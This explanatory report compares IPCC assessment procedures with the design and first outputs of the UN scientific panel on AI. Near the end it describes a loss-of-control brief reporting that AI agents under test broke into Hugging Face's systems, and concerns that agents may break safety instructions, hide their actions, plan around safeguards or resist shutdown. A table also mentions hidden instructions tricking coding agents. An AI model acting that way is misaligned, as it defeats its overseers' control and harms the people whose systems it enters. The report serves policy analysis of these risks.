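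Governments created only the panel and the dialogue from this package. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the terms, which the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process." The dialogue became yearly instead of twice-yearly. ODET now coordinates the panel's support staff, which is some of the work the Advisory Body intended for the AI office it had proposed.

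UN agencies had given the Advisory Body similar advice. More than 40 UN entities contributed to the May 2024 white paper, which concluded that no single institutional model fits every function. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination explained why the aviation, shipping and nuclear models do not transfer easily to AI. Countries spent decades agreeing on safety in those fields, and an aircraft cannot fly until it meets the requirements. Countries still disagree about what counts as safe AI, and developers are meanwhile releasing new systems, some of them open for anyone to copy.

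The agencies saw a case for minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems, which is more than the Advisory Body recommended. They expected several organisations to share the work, as happens in cybersecurity. There, the ITU helps countries set up teams that respond to computer incidents, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, and diplomats discuss attacks by states in a separate forum. The agencies know this work well, but they also had a stake in the matter, since a powerful new AI organisation might take over some of their responsibilities.

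### One body or several

The simplest argument for combining the tasks is that it costs less. One organisation needs one payroll, one set of offices and one team to arrange meetings, and a small foreign ministry has fewer delegations to staff. Work on one task can also help with the others. Scientists who identify a danger can alert the people who write standards, and inspectors can tell both groups what they find in practice. Separate bodies may miss these connections. The Advisory Body found that many UN entities dealt with some aspect of AI, but none covered the whole subject.

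A larger organisation can also offer states something in return for their consent. A government with no advanced AI industry may see little point in accepting inspections unless membership brings computing power and training. The IAEA's offer of nuclear technology gave states a reason to accept safeguards, but it also made the agency responsible for both promoting and policing the same industry.

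The case for separating tasks is strongest for scientific assessment and inspection. A company with unpublished evidence that its model can attack electricity grids might share it with a scientific panel that wants to understand the danger, but would be much more careful if the panel's colleagues could use it to restrict the model. If a scientific finding could trigger an inspection, government delegates would also fight over its wording, and readers would wonder whether the final version reflected the evidence or the bargaining.

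Designers of other scientific panels share this concern. The Global Strategy Lab's *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025), a brief on a planned UN panel on drug-resistant infections, recommends a "firewall" to protect scientific assessments from political influence. But Olugbade and McCarthy, in *Governing Emerging Technologies Globally*, cite research that describes international expert panels as political by nature, because they combine science with policy. Even with a firewall, someone has to choose the experts and decide which questions they answer. Leaving inspections out of a scientific body's duties removes one source of pressure on its scientists, but these choices can still be political.

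Governments can choose more easily by comparing pairs of tasks than by asking whether one body should do everything. Setting standards and verifying compliance work well in the same body, because auditors learn which rules are vague or impossible to check. ICAO already does both. A body that verifies compliance can also provide access to technology, provided that the people who grant access do not decide who has broken the rules. Assessment should be kept separate from verification, because scientists depend on information that companies and governments would hide from an inspector.

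Much of the saving from a single organisation comes from administration, which separate bodies can share. ODET supports both the Panel and the Dialogue, but neither its staff nor the Dialogue's diplomats need to decide what the scientists conclude. A future inspectorate could use the same conference services and payroll, but it would need its own leadership and rules on confidential data, because companies that give information to the Panel must be able to trust that it will not reach the inspectors.

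## How the IPCC turns research into an agreed report

Governments commission an IPCC report and agree its outline, scientists spend several years writing it, and the two groups then go through its summary together, sentence by sentence. A full assessment cycle usually takes six or seven years. The sixth took nearly eight, from October 2015 to July 2023, and produced seven reports, more than any earlier cycle, according to the *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*.

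The IPCC has three working groups: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. The first group's 2021 report is a good example to follow because the IPCC has published dates and numbers for almost every step in producing it.

### The 2021 physical science report, step by step

An assessment starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then meet in plenary, a session open to all 195 members, and decide whether to go ahead. If they do, they agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget. Political disagreements start at this stage, before anyone has written a chapter. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines. Authors still have plenty of freedom over what to write under each heading.

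The dates below come from the IPCC, and the comment counts from an infographic by Corinne Beurtey of the working group's support staff.

| Step | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | May 2017 | Experts drafted an outline in Addis Ababa |
| Plenary decision | September 2017 | Governments approved the outline |
| Nomination | September–October 2017 | Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientists proposed authors |
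| Selection | January 2018 | The elected scientists chose the author teams |
| First draft | April–June 2019 | Experts sent 23,462 comments |
| Second draft | March–June 2020 | Experts and governments sent 51,387 comments |
| Final draft | May–June 2021 | Governments sent 3,158 comments on the summary |
| Approval and acceptance | 6 August 2021 | Governments approved the summary and accepted the full report |

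The team had 234 members from 64 countries, according to the IPCC. Of these, 31 coordinated chapters, 167 were lead authors and 36 were review editors, who checked that the authors dealt properly with comments. All were volunteers, and 63% of the authors were new to the IPCC. Under the IPCC's (2013) rulebook, those who choose the teams should balance scientific views, regions, gender and experience.

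Authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. They can use other material if they justify it and give reviewers access to it. The IPCC says its 2021 report drew on more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January of that year. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 13,487 different references. Because of the deadline, the newest research in the report was already six months old on publication day, a delay that matters little for the climate but would matter a great deal for AI.

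In all, 1,891 experts and 47 governments reviewed the drafts. They sent 78,000 comments, nearly 400 for each chapter author. The other three-quarters of member governments sent none. After publication, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see whether the authors ignored an objection.

Governments endorse different parts of a report to different degrees. They **approve** the Summary for Policymakers, about 30 pages long in this case, by agreeing every line. They **accept** the full report of some 2,500 pages, meaning they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. Its cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. They **adopt** the longer part of the synthesis report that ends a cycle by going through it section by section, a level of endorsement between approval and acceptance.

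The summary must match the chapters, and the chapters' lead authors help check that it does. But after governments approve the summary, the rules also let authors change the chapters to match it. The authors must list these changes in writing, which makes it harder for a diplomatic compromise to enter the chapters unnoticed.

### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use fixed terms to describe how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for this "calibrated language".

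Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is correct. Authors consider the evidence, which they can rate as limited, medium or robust, and how well it agrees, which they can rate as low, medium or high. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* notes that the type, quality and consistency of evidence count as well as the amount. Ten studies that repeat one weak method add less than three that reach the same result using different methods. The authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts the evidence into a level, so the authors have to agree on one through discussion.

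Likelihood is a probability. Authors can use it when they have numbers to support one, from statistics, models or a structured survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap because "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Authors should pick the strongest term that they can defend.

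Fixed terms let readers compare reports written years apart. In 2013, for example, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Because "likely" meant the same thing both times, readers can tell that scientists had narrowed their estimate rather than changed their terms.

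### An AI claim in IPCC language

Consider the claim that AI is destroying entry-level jobs. The evidence includes the American data, which show a fall among young workers, and the Danish data, which show almost no effect. An IPCC-style team would have to break the claim up, perhaps like this:

- In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other workers (*medium confidence*).
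- AI caused most of this fall (*low confidence*).
- Young workers in other rich countries have seen similar falls (*low confidence*; limited evidence, low agreement).

These confidence levels are illustrative. To assign real ones, the team would have to define "exposed", specify which years it was comparing and look for independent datasets. For the second statement, it would also have to rule out other causes, such as higher interest rates or companies cutting staff after overhiring during the pandemic.

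A forecast would be even harder to support. To write that AI will "likely" cut entry-level employment by a tenth within five years, the authors would have to defend a probability of at least 66%. Climate scientists can combine physics, observations and models tested against past warming, but economists have no model of AI and employment with a similar record. The authors could ask a panel of experts for probabilities, but would have to explain why readers should trust those experts. For many questions about AI, they could honestly state only low confidence.

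Claims about what AI systems can do have a different weakness, which is that they can go out of date. A well-supported finding that "current models" fail at a task may be false by the time governments read it. Authors would have to name the model, the date of the test and the tools the model could use, and even a *high confidence* finding would describe only past performance.

### The glacier error

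An IPCC statement can carry a high likelihood rating and still rest on a bad source. In 2007 the IPCC's second working group wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The group had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. The glaciers are too thick to melt that fast. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the working group left it in.

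The sentence appeared in a regional chapter but not in the summary, which delegates debate line by line. By the time the IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, opponents of climate policy were using the mistake to attack the whole report. The mistake showed that the review process could miss an obvious error, but it did not alter the evidence for global warming.

The IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine its procedures. The council published its review at the end of August 2010, and the IPCC made several improvements as a result, according to Hicks and Ward. The council judged the assessment process successful overall. But it found that authors had sometimes claimed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence, and that some review comments had not received a proper answer. It also thought the IPCC needed stronger management and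 a conflict-of-interest policy.

The IPCC's reforms began with guidance on the use of literature, the role of review editors and uncertainty, along with a protocol for correcting errors. In November 2011, at a session in Kampala, the IPCC adopted revised procedures for preparing and reviewing reports (IPCC, 2011). That year it also created an executive committee that could act between plenaries.

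These rules would probably have caught the glacier error if a review editor had insisted on an answer to the reviewers' questions. The weak source should also have stood out once authors had to justify material from outside the journals. But the editors of the 2021 report had to oversee tens of thousands of comments, and no procedure can guarantee that a volunteer will notice an important one. No error since has done the IPCC comparable damage, which is encouraging but does not prove that the reforms are the reason.

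### How governments approve a summary

The approval session is the most political part of the process. Delegates and authors meet for about a week and go through the draft summary sentence by sentence. A delegate may object that a sentence is unclear, overstates the evidence or prescribes policy. The authors explain what the chapters support and suggest new wording. If the dispute continues, a smaller group works on it separately. The scientists who lead the working group chair the session and move on only when nobody objects any longer.

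Governments can block any sentence, and authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. This makes it hard for delegates to insert a false statement but fairly easy to have something made vaguer or removed.

Around 120 governments attend the plenary sessions, but only about 40 take an active part, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025). Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so rich countries do not run the meetings alone. But when a session overruns, delegates from poorer countries whose travel the IPCC pays for may have to leave before the end, when the hardest sentences are often settled.

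Companies and campaign groups used to intervene too. At the approval of Working Group I's summary in 1995, observers saw members of the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry lobby, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to slow the meeting. The IPCC then restricted outside groups' role in approval. They can still nominate authors and comment on drafts, so they can contribute evidence without bargaining over the conclusions.

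### What approval buys

Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have already agreed to. In UN climate negotiations, the agreed view is "usually not called into question", according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025). Negotiators can then spend their time on who should cut emissions instead of on whether emissions cause warming. Officials also learn the science as they prepare for the approval session, because they must work out which findings matter to their country.

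The commitment has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the climate conference in Katowice "welcome" the report. They blocked this endorsement without disputing any particular finding. A government can also leave the IPCC, as the United States announced in January 2026 that it would.

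Buck and colleagues use the same argument to explain why AI could not take over the IPCC's work. A language model can summarise thousands of papers far faster than volunteers can, but it cannot make Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu agree on the result. Buck and colleagues also warn that interest groups could use AI to produce "shadow" versions of a report from the same research, and they expect governments to respond by defending the official text more firmly. If so, an agreed summary would become more valuable as other summaries became easier to produce.

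### What approval costs

The best-known cut to an IPCC summary came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the third working group's summary on mitigation. They removed figures from the draft that grouped countries by the World Bank's income categories. The figures showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for much of the recent growth in emissions.

Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate convention divides countries into groups and expects developed ones to take the lead. Delegates feared that income categories would lead to new obligations in the treaty they were due to complete in Paris the next year. Because the summary needed everyone's consent, the figures were cut from it and remained only in the full report, where far fewer people would look for them.

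Some authors were angry that governments had removed accurate data. Others thought the objection had some merit, because every way of grouping countries favours somebody. A chart of emissions since 1850 would have drawn attention to Europe and the United States, and a chart of emissions per person would have made India's emissions look very low. The delegates could have printed several charts side by side, but they cut the figures instead, which left ministers with less information about a question that the Paris negotiators could not avoid.

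The need for consensus also makes the language more cautious. Authors know that delegates will challenge any wording open to objection, so they may soften a sentence before the session starts. This effect is hard to measure because the bolder version never appears in a draft.

A summary of a report on AI would give governments similar reasons to object. A chart that ranked countries by the number of dangerous models their companies had released would embarrass two governments in particular, and either could block it under the IPCC's rules. A chart that grouped the same models by type of harm would probably be approved, but readers would not learn which countries the models came from.

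### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

Governments can also prevent the IPCC from setting a report's publication date. The seventh cycle began in July 2023. Keating's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in January 2024 governments agreed to publish the cycle's final synthesis in 2029, but could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that have to come first. They failed again at each of the next four sessions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes contentious debates at every session of the cycle.

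The argument is about the "global stocktake", a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that authors need time for rigorous work and that countries with few experts need time to review it (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

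At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists all four. Each would publish the physical science report in April or May 2028. The fastest would publish the other two reports in July and September 2028, and the slowest in April and July 2029. After six failed sessions, governments remain nine or ten months apart on when to publish those two reports.

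The case for more time has some merit. The IPCC chose the 2021 report's authors about 42 months before governments approved it, although the pandemic caused part of the delay. Authors for the new physical science report were selected in August 2025 and would have about 33 months. But all the options shorten that report's schedule, so this cannot explain the deadlock. Speed would also help less than it seems, because even the fastest option would deliver only the first report by June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase ends. The other two would arrive in time for ministers at the summit but too late for the experts' detailed discussions.

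The rules allow countries with quite different motives to delay the same decision. Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and have an obvious interest in weaker climate policy. Kenya has no such interest, but a small ministry struggles to review three very long drafts in quick succession.

The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the Addis Ababa meeting without a decision on the dates or the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session reports that he called it a "profound disappointment". The two issues had become linked because some countries thought certain budget proposals favoured one timetable. Without an approved budget, the secretariat could not have paid for meetings of authors or governments in 2027, even with money it already had.

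Governments met again online in the first week of December. Early on 4 December they agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and put off the decision on the timetable until their next meeting, in Singapore in March. Skea described the budget as a "severe compromise". In its press release, the IPCC welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the release "misleading" and said the IPCC could continue, but under very difficult conditions. A negotiator from Chad later told Carbon Brief that more than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to attend online, and that fewer than ten managed to take part (*Q&A*, 2026).

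Skea said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. By that standard, governments have now missed the deadline. Each postponement brought the countries that wanted a later date closer to getting one, without their having to persuade the others.

### Whether the reports changed policy

The IPCC's supporters often begin their case with the climate convention. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, the General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments adopted the convention in 1992. This sequence is consistent with the claim that the science led to the treaty.

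Governments were considering a treaty before the IPCC had written anything. The General Assembly's 1988 resolution asked the new panel for elements of a possible convention, and in November 1989 ministers meeting at Noordwijk in the Netherlands discussed how to stabilise emissions. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the IPCC "may not have been the main driver" but that its reports gave negotiators a shared base of knowledge. That seems right. Without the reports, the politics might still have produced some kind of convention, but the delegates would have had to argue about the science while negotiating it.

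The 2015 Paris Agreement set a goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" and trying for 1.5°C. The lower figure entered the agreement mainly through the diplomacy of small island states, which had been demanding it for years, although many people credit the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, with informing the goal. Governments invited the IPCC to write a report on 1.5°C only after the figure was in the agreement, and the IPCC's work then made it harder to dismiss.

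That 2018 report probably changed policy. It found that in pathways that keep warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals. Britain's official climate advisers drew on the report when they recommended a net-zero target for 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. Many other governments soon chose the same date. The IPCC's influence is easier to see here than in 1992 because officials put a specific date from the report into law.

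Global carbon dioxide emissions have nevertheless continued to rise since 2018, apart from a fall during the pandemic. The rise is a warning against expecting an AI assessment to make governments act, though it is not a fair test of the report's quality, because the IPCC has no power to cut emissions itself. Reports can settle factual disputes and supply a target, but governments' decisions still depend on voters, costs and lobbying.

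Success has also made the IPCC's work harder. When governments created the stocktake, they made the IPCC's reports a formal source for judging the world's collective progress and guiding countries' next emissions targets. A government that does not want pressure to cut emissions faster now has a reason to care when the reports are published, which helps explain why governments fought over the timetable for three years.

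### What other panels have borrowed

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, is the body most like the IPCC. Governments founded it in 2012, partly because so few of the officials for whom the earlier Global Biodiversity Assessment was written had read it. IPBES kept the IPCC's main features, including volunteer authors, outside review and line-by-line approval of summaries. Its changes included having a group of 25 experts, five from each UN region, oversee the scientific work, and treating Indigenous peoples' knowledge as evidence alongside published research. It also helps countries train their own experts, which is not one of the IPCC's functions.

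IPBES also writes reports on narrower subjects. Its first, in 2016, covered pollinators such as bees, three years before it published a global assessment. An agriculture ministry could use the pollination report without waiting for the global assessment. The same approach would suit AI, because a regulator worried about hiring software has little need for a chapter on biological weapons.

Hughes and colleagues examined what the planned UN panel on antimicrobial resistance, or drug-resistant infections, could learn from the IPCC. They drew on more than 40 interviews from Hughes's earlier work, observation of approval sessions, and new interviews and discussions with people who had worked in or studied the IPCC. These people know the IPCC well, but their experience cannot show how a different procedure would have turned out.

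The study's main advice is to involve the people who will have to act on a report, starting when the panel decides what to ask. A health ministry, for example, is more likely to use findings on a problem it helped choose. The study also recommends lasting support for poorer countries, because paying for an expert's flight does not give that person time to read or access to journals. Finally, it recommends that the new panel regularly review its own methods, as the IPCC had to do after the glacier error.

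The participants disagreed about whether the new panel needs line-by-line approval. Some thought governments would feel enough ownership of the report if they approved the outline and reviewed the drafts. Authors would then decide the final text. Governments would still control the questions, but they would not have the power they used in Berlin to delete answers they disliked. They would also find it easier to ignore the report, because they would not have agreed to its wording.

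That bargain looks better for AI than for climate change. The IPCC's rules normally give experts eight weeks to review a first draft, and governments and experts at least eight weeks to review the second. In 2021, governments then had nearly seven weeks to comment on the final summary before they met to approve it. Those three rounds would take more than five months of a yearly cycle, not counting the time authors need to write and to answer comments.

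## How the UN scientific panel on AI works and what it has published

The Panel wrote its first report in about three months, and no government had to approve the text. General Assembly resolution 79/325 allows this because it specifies what the 40 members must produce but leaves most of the method to them. By the end of November 2026, they had published a preliminary report and two thematic briefs, one on losing control of AI agents and one on how countries can build their ability to use AI.

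### What the resolution asks for

The first clause of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits the Panel's members to existing research, so they do not run their own tests on AI models. Besides the yearly report, they can write thematic briefs on any subject they think needs one. They can start writing about a new development immediately, whereas IPCC authors must wait for governments to agree an outline.

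The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may elect up to three vice-chairs. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. The members may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not require anyone outside the Panel to review a draft.

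Governments can comment on the panel's findings but cannot edit them or vote on their wording. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views, and they present the annual report at the Dialogue. Delegates can object to findings on either occasion.

The preamble restricts the Panel to non-military AI, but the same model often has both civilian and military uses. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs electricity grids, the Panel may assess what criminals could do with it but not what an army could. The members apply the same limit to chemical and biological risks. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, had warned that the exclusion could leave out many dual-use systems.

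Under the last clause, the Assembly "may" decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. That review is due during the Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. If the review comes early in the session, delegates will have only one full annual report to judge. The first members serve until early 2029, so the Assembly could change their duties before their terms end.

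### How the text changed in negotiation

Costa Rica and Spain issued a "zero draft" in March 2025 and four revisions by mid-July, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The zero draft split the Panel into a committee of 20 experts to run the work and a committee of 40 to contribute to it, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the first revision, which merged the two committees but added a "Plenary on AI" in which governments would discuss the Panel's work and give it input. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* of June 2025, dropped the plenary.

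| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Two committees, of 20 and 40 members (zero draft) | One panel of 40 | Dropped |
| Government oversight | A Plenary on AI, meeting twice a year (rev1) | A dialogue with the Assembly up to twice a year | Weakened |
| Choosing members | An independent appointment committee (rev1) | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | Dropped |
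| Named topics | Gaps in countries' capacity and biases in models (zero draft) | Opportunities, risks and impacts in general | Dropped |
| Working groups | No mention (rev2) | Allowed "as needed" | Restored in rev3 |
| Conflicts of interest | Encouragement to disclose (rev2) | Duty to disclose | Strengthened |
| Military AI | A passing reference to the Compact's non-military scope (rev2) | An explicit exclusion | Added |
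| Political follow-up | Negotiations on a declaration (rev4) | Consultations on "common understandings" | Weakened |
| Review | The Panel "shall be reviewed" (rev2) | The Assembly "may" consider whether its terms continue | Weakened |

The zero draft's named topics come from the clause that the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduced in its comments, ICC (2025).

The plenary was the most important loss, because it would have given governments a permanent forum for steering the Panel. According to Oweke's June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited channel through which governments could offer guidance on administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

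Global Partners Digital objected to the same revision for nearly the opposite reason. It called rev2 "a clear regression" because the new appointment process relied more on states and gave outside groups less of a role. The two complaints are compatible because governments lost a say in the Panel's daily work but kept the final decision on who sits on it.

In mid-June the main bloc of developing countries and China said they could not support the draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* and asked for more help with national AI policy. A week later, rev3 of the text added a clause on capacity-building and a requirement for balanced geographic representation, and the timing suggests these changes were a concession. Governments were still bargaining over the political follow-up in July, when rev4 proposed a negotiated declaration on AI governance. The final text calls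 only for consultations, so the Panel's findings will feed into something looser than a declaration.

### The Oxford alternative

Researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had proposed a way to keep governments involved without giving each of them a veto. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended three layers:

- a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, to approve the choice of experts and the annual report;
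- a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, to write that report;
- four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, covering capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development.

Each group would publish its own report and update it six months later, and could write about urgent topics in between. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry. The experts' draft of the annual report would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any council member that disagreed could add a footnote.

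Under the IPCC's rules, either of two governments could block a chart showing their companies releasing the most dangerous AI models. On the Oxford council, blocking the chart would take two-thirds of the 40 members, or 27, so the two governments would need 25 others to join them. Otherwise, they could only get a footnote. This rule would probably have made it harder for governments to cut the emissions figures from the 2014 climate summary.

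The same rule would also let the Oxford council overrule its experts if 27 states agreed, whereas IPCC authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Fourteen states could also block approval of the whole report. If seats on the council roughly followed UN membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 27 or 28 of them, which helps explain why rich countries might prefer no council.

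Governments did not adopt the council or the voting rule, and they left decisions about working groups to the Panel. The plan would also have been harder to staff, since its working groups alone would have needed 60 to 80 experts.

### Working without a rulebook

In the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, IPBES, a plenary of governments sets the rules for preparing and approving reports, handling conflicts of interest and making decisions. Oweke points out that the Panel has no such plenary and that its founding resolution does not explain how to write the rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules they will later administer. They must do this on a yearly cycle, with 40 members who live far apart, meet mostly online and are largely unfamiliar with UN procedure.

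Three weeks before the preliminary report appeared, Oweke argued that the Panel needed rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. He also argued that the procedures it chose before the first annual report would determine whether it commanded authority.

The Panel has so far published little about its methods. According to the FAQ, members must disclose their interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The FAQ gives no procedure for choosing evidence, answering reviewers or settling disagreements. The preliminary report contains a few working rules. Members had "full discretion" over the content and needed only broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous.

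Broad consensus is a sensible rule for a body that has a few months to write a report. It stops one member from holding up publication, which any government can do at the IPCC. But the Panel does not record which findings divided its members, so readers cannot tell whether two people objected to a sentence or fifteen did. Footnotes like those in the Oxford plan would fix this with little extra work.

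### The preliminary report

Between their first meeting in March and the publication of their report on 1 July, the members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They organised their findings into seven domains. The report's account of how it was prepared mentions no outside review of drafts, and it presents wider consultation as a later step. By comparison, drafts of the IPCC's 2021 report received 78,000 review comments.

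| Domain | A main finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | Capabilities are improving fast and may be accelerating | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built tools work where good local services support them | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, within a network that offered follow-up care |
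| Economy | Gains on single tasks may not add up to growth across the economy | Forecasts range from under 1% of extra productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation |
| Security and environment | AI agents give attackers new openings | Instructions hidden in documents or code tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Developers can make a model more persuasive, whether or not its claims are true | Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% |
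| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages badly | A translation from Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
| Governance | Few policy tools come with evidence that they work | A count of over 40 types of instrument found that they rarely measure real-world effects |

Some of this evidence is strong. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice results by 48% compared with no AI, and a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers improved them by 127%. When researchers later tested what the pupils had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice scores, while the tutoring version reduced this harm. An education ministry can act on this because the experiment showed that the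 chatbot's design affected how much pupils learned.

The evidence on elections is much weaker, and the report treats it inconsistently. In one chapter the members write that there are "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes. They are far more careful in a later case study, where they describe AI-generated voice messages telling people not to vote, a platform that disputed claims about its algorithm, and a court's annulment of a presidential election, and acknowledge that experts disagree about AI's role. A minister who read only the first passage would be more certain than the cases justify. The Panel does not use a scale of confidence levels. IPCC authors would have had to attach a confidence level to the claim, which would probably have exposed the inconsistency.

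Outside reviewers might also have caught some small mistakes. The executive summary starts a comparison of jobs in 1945 and names no country, while the economics chapter starts it in 1940 and limits it to the United States. The report also describes a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, but the increase it gives, from 20 or 30 to 423, is at least 1,300%. Neither mistake changes a conclusion, but the glacier error also began as a small mistake in a regional chapter.

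The panel's members list seven areas where they cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, the chance that it will help terrorists make biological weapons, and whether AI governance works. This list may be the most useful part of the report for research funders because it shows where new studies would help governments most.

Staying "non-prescriptive" proved harder. The chapter on information and democracy calls for regulating persuasive systems as well as their outputs, and describes this as the most urgent governance shift "required". Another passage says legal incentives are "needed" to make companies build safer systems. The governance chapter presents a UN-based platform for talks with developers as "one promising option". All three may be good advice, but governments at an IPCC approval session would almost certainly have removed or softened the first two. Governments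 that oppose such rules can cite these statements as evidence that the Panel has exceeded its mandate.

Some statements at the launch went further than the report. Gill, whose office supports the Panel, said its findings on inequality were "independently verified", but the members had synthesised other people's studies, which does not amount to checking them. The co-chairs described the report more modestly as a common baseline for governments, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

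### The brief on losing control

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Panel published an advance unedited version of a brief on the case.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Loss of control requires three conditions: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The publication quotes Bengio as saying that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

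The brief gives two explanations for what happened. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards had not kept up with the agents' abilities, in which case better security would fix the problem. The members are more worried that current training methods may lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Such an agent might understand a safeguard and plan around it, so security that works on today's agents could fail on later ones.

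One incident cannot show how often agents behave this way. The members consider it alongside wider research on misaligned agents and avoid predicting a severe loss of control, but they don't treat the uncertainty as reassuring. This is reasonable, because the July report had relied mainly on laboratory evidence that models would break safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and a break-in at a real company makes those results harder to dismiss as laboratory artefacts.

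The brief goes slightly beyond the Panel's role of synthesizing research, which usually means drawing on many studies, and is closer to an accident investigation. Air accident investigators can demand the flight recorder, but the resolution gives the Panel no power to demand records from OpenAI or Hugging Face. The members cite aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned from incident reports and independent scrutiny, though they doubt that those methods will be enough for more capable agents.

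### The brief on capacity, and plans for 2027

The second brief appeared shortly before the Barbados summit in November. Its main finding is that a country does not have to build the most powerful models to benefit from AI. It can use existing systems, adapt freely available ones or build smaller tools for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the results of all three approaches depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. Of these, the panel's members consider data to have the most value for reuse but the least investment.

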